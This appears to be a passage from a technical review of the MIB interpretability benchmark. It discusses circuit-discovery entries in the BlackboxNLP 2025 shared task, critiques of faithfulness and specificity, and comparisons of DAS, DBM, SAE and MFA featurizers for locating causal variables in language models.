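In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a public competition on MIB. Four teams entered ten methods across both tracks (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Eight of the methods, from three teams, were in the circuit track. Those teams' papers share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*.

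Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It had the highest CPR in all three combinations of task and model they submitted results for, including 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they use them to pick edges. An edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and removed edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges, and chose the whole set by integer programming instead of adding edges one at a time.

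The evidence on this entry's CMD scores is mixed, although Arad and colleagues describe them as especially strong. It beat EAP-IG-inputs by 0.01 in three of nine combinations, tied in three and did worse in three. One of the losses was large, at 0.45 against 0.14 for multiple choice on Llama-3.1. The entry did better on CPR, leading in seven of the nine combinations. However, the published table compares the entries' private-set scores with baseline scores that match MIB's public results. On the private set, EAP-IG-inputs and the new entry both scored 1.89 for IOI on GPT-2 Small.

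The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked well for IOI on GPT-2 Small (a CPR of 2.24) but not on Qwen-2.5 (0.35). Many cells in the results table are empty, and nobody compared the methods' running times, so the competition didn't produce an overall winner.

A newer attribution method, RelP, replaces EAP-IG's repeated gradient calculations with a single one. It treats attention weights, normalization factors and part of each activation function as constants while computing the gradient, so that the model behaves more linearly, as EAP assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested RelP in MIB on Llama-3.1 and describes it as the best attribution method on the benchmark. Its average CMD of 0.08 beats EAP-IG-inputs (0.10) but only ties with plain EAP. RelP was clearly ahead of EAP on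 ARC Challenge (0.15 against 0.18) but behind it on ARC Easy and multiple choice. The paper reports only CMD, and only for its best version of RelP, so the result supports RelP as an alternative to EAP-IG that needs less computation more than as the new best method.

### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

All these comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They ran four circuit-finding methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, 30 times each on tasks such as IOI, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then used another set to count how often it gave the same answer as the full model (or, on one task, a correct answer).

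The circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, with EAP-IG having the highest rate. These figures use a faithfulness score based on the whole output distribution. With a score based on the logit difference, the closest equivalent to MIB's score, the rate was 16.4% across all four methods.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the intervention. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals may disrupt one circuit more than another. For 100 reversed pairs, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 restorations per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration gave the better-behaved circuit the higher faithfulness score, and this held on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, though restored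 signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed.

It is less clear that selecting by faithfulness led to the wrong mechanism. The second measure also runs the circuit with values outside it taken from other prompts, so it is another form of faithfulness with coarser scoring. Two such measures can disagree when a small change is enough to switch the model's answer. The average loss among the reversed pairs was small, about one to two percentage points.

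The result is mainly a reason to distrust small gaps between methods in MIB. Geng and colleagues compared single circuits from repeated runs of one method, and these are often very similar. CPR and CMD instead combine results from ten circuit sizes, and the leaderboard averages over tasks. Such reversals are therefore unlikely to overturn the gap between edge and node circuits on CMD, but they could easily change the order of methods that differ by 0.01. Averaging over sizes would not help if the replaced signals disadvantaged the same kind of circuit at every size.

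### Faithful circuits that aren't specific to a task

A circuit can also be faithful without revealing much about how the model does a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Li and Subramani examined circuits for six tasks, including IOI and ARC, in five models. They tested whether the same parts appear across examples of one task (consistency), and whether removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity).

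Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. With EAP-IG, 88.6% of the parts in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, because circuits for different tasks shared many of the same MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani instead built circuits from the hidden units of MLP layers, this gap rose to 29.4 points, but only 3.9% of the parts in a typical example's circuit were common to at least half of the examples.

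The researchers' circuits are sets of nodes, and they mostly set removed parts to zero. MIB's best methods select edges and use counterfactual values instead. Two edge circuits can share most of their nodes but connect them differently. But MIB doesn't test specificity, so a circuit of general-purpose components could score well on every task.

The circuits also differed greatly depending on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Yet the two methods have similar CMD scores on MIB, which suggests that quite different circuits can be about equally faithful.

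One faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. They used the same faithfulness formula as MIB. With 5% of Llama-3.1's edges, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found on each task separately did no better on their own task (0.92 and 0.60) and scored 0.12 or less on the other. Most of the mixed circuit's edges were each in only one of the two separate circuits, so it was largely a combination of both.

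Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A method can therefore score well on one of MIB's tasks even if it has merged several mechanisms into one circuit.

Separating them would require explaining what the components do, which MIB doesn't score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this. It uses models with known circuits to test whether AI agents can explain the parts of a circuit and how those parts work together.

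## How does MIB compare methods for finding causal variables, and which did best?

MIB's other track tests claims about what a model represents, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. An entry for a variable consists of a featurizer, its inverse, a location in the model, and a list of features that supposedly hold the variable. The location is a hidden vector, usually the residual stream at some layer and token. The right option isn't at the same token in every prompt, so entrants can also upload a short program that picks the token, as Arad and colleagues explain.

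MIB then swaps the proposed features between pairs of test prompts and reports interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the language model's answer matches the causal model's. It leaves out pairs on which the language model makes a mistake without any intervention. For their baselines, Mueller and colleagues tried a few hand-picked tokens at each layer and kept the best one. They report the average over all layers, with the best layer in brackets, so "75 (85)" means 75% on average and 85% at the best layer.

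### One swap, two predictions

One of MIB's questions states that a box is brown and asks for its colour. The options are A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown), so the model should answer "D". Suppose the counterfactual question labels its options K, L, M and N, and its right answer is the second, L.

The causal model for this task first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. If the swapped features hold the position, the model should pick the second option of the original question and answer "B". If they hold the answer letter, it should answer "L", which isn't one of the original options. Swapping the entire vector can't produce both results at the same place, so a method has to separate the two variables to do well on both.

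MIB also uses counterfactuals that change only the position or only the letters. When only the letters change, the position is the same in both prompts, so swapping the position should leave the answer unchanged. An intervention with no effect therefore passes about a third of the position test. Muratore and Mathis confirmed this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), where swapping randomly chosen directions scored 33.

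For the answer letter, the best-layer score is a poor way to compare methods. At the last layer and last token, the model is about to output the letter, so swapping the whole vector there is bound to work. The layer average can understate how good a method is, because a model may represent a variable in only a few layers, and then even a perfect method would have a low average.

### The other variables

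| Task | Causal variables | Models | Score if the swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | answer position; answer letter | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 | about 33; about 0 |
| ARC Easy | answer position; answer letter | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 33; about 0 |
| Two-digit addition | carry | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 25 |
| RAVEL (cities only) | country; continent; language | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | about 50 |
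| IOI | position and name of the subject | GPT-2 Small | scored differently |

In MIB's version of RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute and half ask about another attribute. A single accuracy score therefore measures what the Disentangle score does, and 50 again means that the method has not separated the attributes.

For IOI, the baselines work on four attention heads that earlier research had linked to avoiding the repeated name. The causal model predicts a number instead of a word, namely the gap between the logits of the two names:

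$$0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T.$$

Here $P$ is 1 normally and −1 if the swap inverts the subject's position, and $T$ is defined the same way for the subject's name. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. DAS had the lowest error for both position (2.20) and name (2.08), against 2.22 and 2.35 for DBM. These errors are large, since a mean squared error of 2.08 means a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, and inverting the name should move the gap by only about 1.5. Part of the error would remain even with perfect features, because the formula predicts the same gap for every sentence.

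### DAS leads almost everywhere

The table shows one variable from each of the other tasks, plus a second one from RAVEL.

| Method | Continent, Gemma-2 | Country, Llama-3.1 | Position (multiple choice), Gemma-2 | Position (ARC), Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 58 (64) | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| DBM | 66 (71) | 53 (59) | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
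| DBM on PCA | 63 (70) | 48 (54) | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 47 (53) | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average across layers for every variable except the carry in Gemma-2. At the best layer, it often scores slightly below the top method on the answer letter, where swapping the whole vector scores 99 or 100.

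The evidence for an answer-position variable is good. DAS scored 93 in Gemma-2 and found the variable first at the correct letter's token in the middle layers, then at the last token, which is the order the causal model suggests.

For the carry, though, DAS scored only 31 (35) in Gemma-2, and the other methods did about as badly. Mueller and colleagues describe this as chance level. (The carry scores here are from the latest version of their paper; the conference version gives different ones.) The Llama-3.1 score was higher, at 54 (65), but half of the test pairs can't distinguish a carry from a tens digit. One such pair is 17+75=92 and 11+71=82. Removing the carry from the first sum gives 82, and so does copying the tens digit of the second. Mueller and colleagues think the tens digit is the more likely explanation, because whole-vector swaps that worked on these pairs failed on random ones.

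MIB suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't find. It also suggests that the gap between the models may come from how they split up numbers. Llama-3.1 treats a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 treats each digit as a separate token.

### Is it fair to train on the test score?

DAS trains on the same kind of match that MIB scores, although MIB scores it on new prompts. Mueller and colleagues say they are not surprised that DAS did best. They call it a "skyline", a high mark for judging methods that learn their features without labels.

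DBM and DAS train on the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain why DAS does better. But DAS also has far more parameters to fit. For RAVEL in Llama-3.1, it learns 512 directions of 4,096 numbers each, about two million in total, whereas DBM on the plain vector learns 4,096 weights. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions are generally better units of analysis than single dimensions. That is probably right, since the 2024 results on Llama2-7B also support it, but some of DAS's advantage may come from the extra parameters.

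However, training on the score doesn't guarantee a high score. DAS had about 30,000 examples for the carry and still failed in Gemma-2, which suggests that a linear subspace can't be made to imitate every variable a researcher chooses.

Muratore and Mathis's method helps show which part of the supervision matters. Like DAS, it learns a linear subspace by swapping, but its training targets come from the model's own output probabilities. The researcher lists the possible answers to each prompt and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. If the model puts 82% of its probability on the second option of the counterfactual question, the target after the swap is 82% on the second option of the base question.

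On ARC, multiple choice and the carry, this method matched or beat DAS's best-layer score in all but two of twelve cases, and was about a point behind in those two. For example, it scored 97 (100) for the answer letter in ARC in Llama-3.1, against 88 (99) for DAS. However, it used more data and more training than MIB's baseline, and the two methods performed about the same when data and training were equal. It scored below DAS on all the RAVEL variables. The results suggest that training on the effects of swaps sets DAS apart from unsupervised methods more than access to the correct answers does.

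Training a subspace on correct answers can make it worse at explaining the model. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on ARC questions and tested them on pairs where Gemma-2 gets the counterfactual question wrong. After the swap, the model reproduced that wrong answer in 85.9% of pairs with their method, compared with 72.1% with a subspace trained on correct answers. MIB filters out such questions, so we can learn little from its scores about how a model arrives at its mistakes.

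DAS is also slow, because it needs a separate training run for every layer and token tested. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, narrow the search first. They record how swaps at each location change the model's output, then match these effects to the ones the causal model predicts. On MIB's multiple-choice task in Gemma-2, running DAS only at the locations selected this way was about 20 times faster than a full search and almost as accurate. Even without learning any subspace, their method came within 3.5 points of DAS.

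### SAE features against neurons

Despite their popularity, SAE features did no better than neurons in MIB. Averaged across layers, DBM scored lower on SAE features than on neurons in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 4 points on RAVEL and 6 to 14 on the two multiple-choice tasks. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three comparisons, by one point each.

This result is about dimensions of the residual stream, so it doesn't affect the case for MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues and Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap made in 2026.

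The result is limited evidence about SAEs in general. MIB tests only variables chosen in advance, not the discovery of unexpected concepts. It covers just two public collections of SAEs, and Mueller and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for good settings. For multiple choice, the mask also had only about 300 training examples for learning which features to pick. But the gap was just as large on ARC, which had about 9,000 examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main problem.

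Scores also depend on the details of the test. GemmaScope scored between 56 and 72 at its best layers on MIB's version of RAVEL, but 0.76 (76 on MIB's scale) on SAEBench's version. Newer SAE designs have scored even higher on SAEBench, so the weak SAE results may be partly due to the use of older collections.

Mueller and colleagues note that their finding agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, where SAEs performed poorly compared with simple methods. Steering means altering a model's hidden vectors so that the model writes about a chosen concept. This is a different task from isolating a variable, so the agreement makes it less likely that SAEs did badly only because of a quirk of MIB.

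A lack of labels doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tested another way of learning features without labels, called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Geiger is one of the paper's authors. MFA divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and describes each vector by its region's centre and a small offset:

$$h \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

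where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions in which vectors in that region vary, and $z$ says how far to go along each. As with SAEs, DBM then selects the relevant pieces.

| Variable | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
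| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat SAEs on every variable and slightly beat DAS on continents. Using only the region centres left the RAVEL scores in Gemma-2 almost unchanged but cut the answer position score from 80 to 39. This suggests that a city's continent depends on which region its vector falls in, while answer position depends on the offset within a region.

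The comparison favours MFA somewhat. Shafran and colleagues trained it on MIB's training prompts, while the SAEs had learned from general text. They also scored it on the validation set and copied the other methods' scores from MIB. Their steering test, which follows AxBench's procedure, avoids the first problem because MFA learned from general text there too. Prompting the model beat both methods in that test. MFA's median score was about double that of the SAEs in Gemma-2 and about a third higher in Llama-3.1, although it did less well at one of the two Llama layers.

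### Non-linear featurizers

The largest gains over DAS on RAVEL came from two variants of DAS that one team entered in the 2025 shared task. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and the other also adds a small neural network. In Llama-3.1, the simpler variant raised the layer average from 58 to 70 for country, 75 to 84 for continent and 63 to 72 for language. The more complex one scored almost the same. On the carry, where a non-linear method might have found what DAS missed, the simpler variant scored 53 (65), no better than DAS.

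These gains may have little to do with non-linear representations. According to Arad and colleagues, the added network is active only during training. If the final swap is close to an ordinary linear one, the entry may just be a better way to train DAS. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible featurizer could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

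Their warning draws on a proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It shows that if a researcher may use any invertible map as a featurizer, every network that meets five conditions can be matched perfectly to every algorithm for its task. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden vector at any layer.
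- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that you can always tell from a hidden vector which prompt it came from, and the third means that some vector will always produce the desired answer. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table from prompts to answers, so the swaps come out as predicted because of the map rather than the model's own structure.

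Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps are sometimes easy to learn. They matched language models with random weights, which can't do anything useful, to an algorithm for IOI with 100% accuracy. These models don't even meet the fifth condition. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But they too sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so allowing only linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

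On IOI, the non-linear map failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training data. MIB's private IOI set uses new names, so it might expose a map like this, but the shared-task team didn't enter IOI. Running the same featurizer on a model with random weights would be another useful control.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to an old worry in philosophy, which Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. In response, they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map still gives a researcher control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict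 what the network will do on untried inputs, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to predict this.

They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the results of two comparisons, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad, even if it fitted the original test well.

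Their reply is weaker where it says that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly hard to learn, even with multi-layered networks. That was true of one algorithm, for which accuracy stayed around 50%, but several others reached near-perfect scores. The two groups otherwise agree on a good deal, including that generalization should be central to this kind of analysis. Without an assumption about how networks store information, Sutter and colleagues consider causal abstraction empty, while Geiger and colleagues still see it as a useful minimal definition.

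Muratore and Mathis tested whether linear subspaces for answer position in Gemma-2, including one from DAS, generalize to new option labels. They trained the subspaces on questions with the original letter labels. With lowercase letters, every subspace worked on all pairs. When only the counterfactual question had digits for labels, the swap still moved the answer to the right position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base question had digits, this fell to between 45% and 49%, even though the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace seems to hold a position variable that doesn't depend on the labels, but with digits the model also relies on something else to choose its answer.
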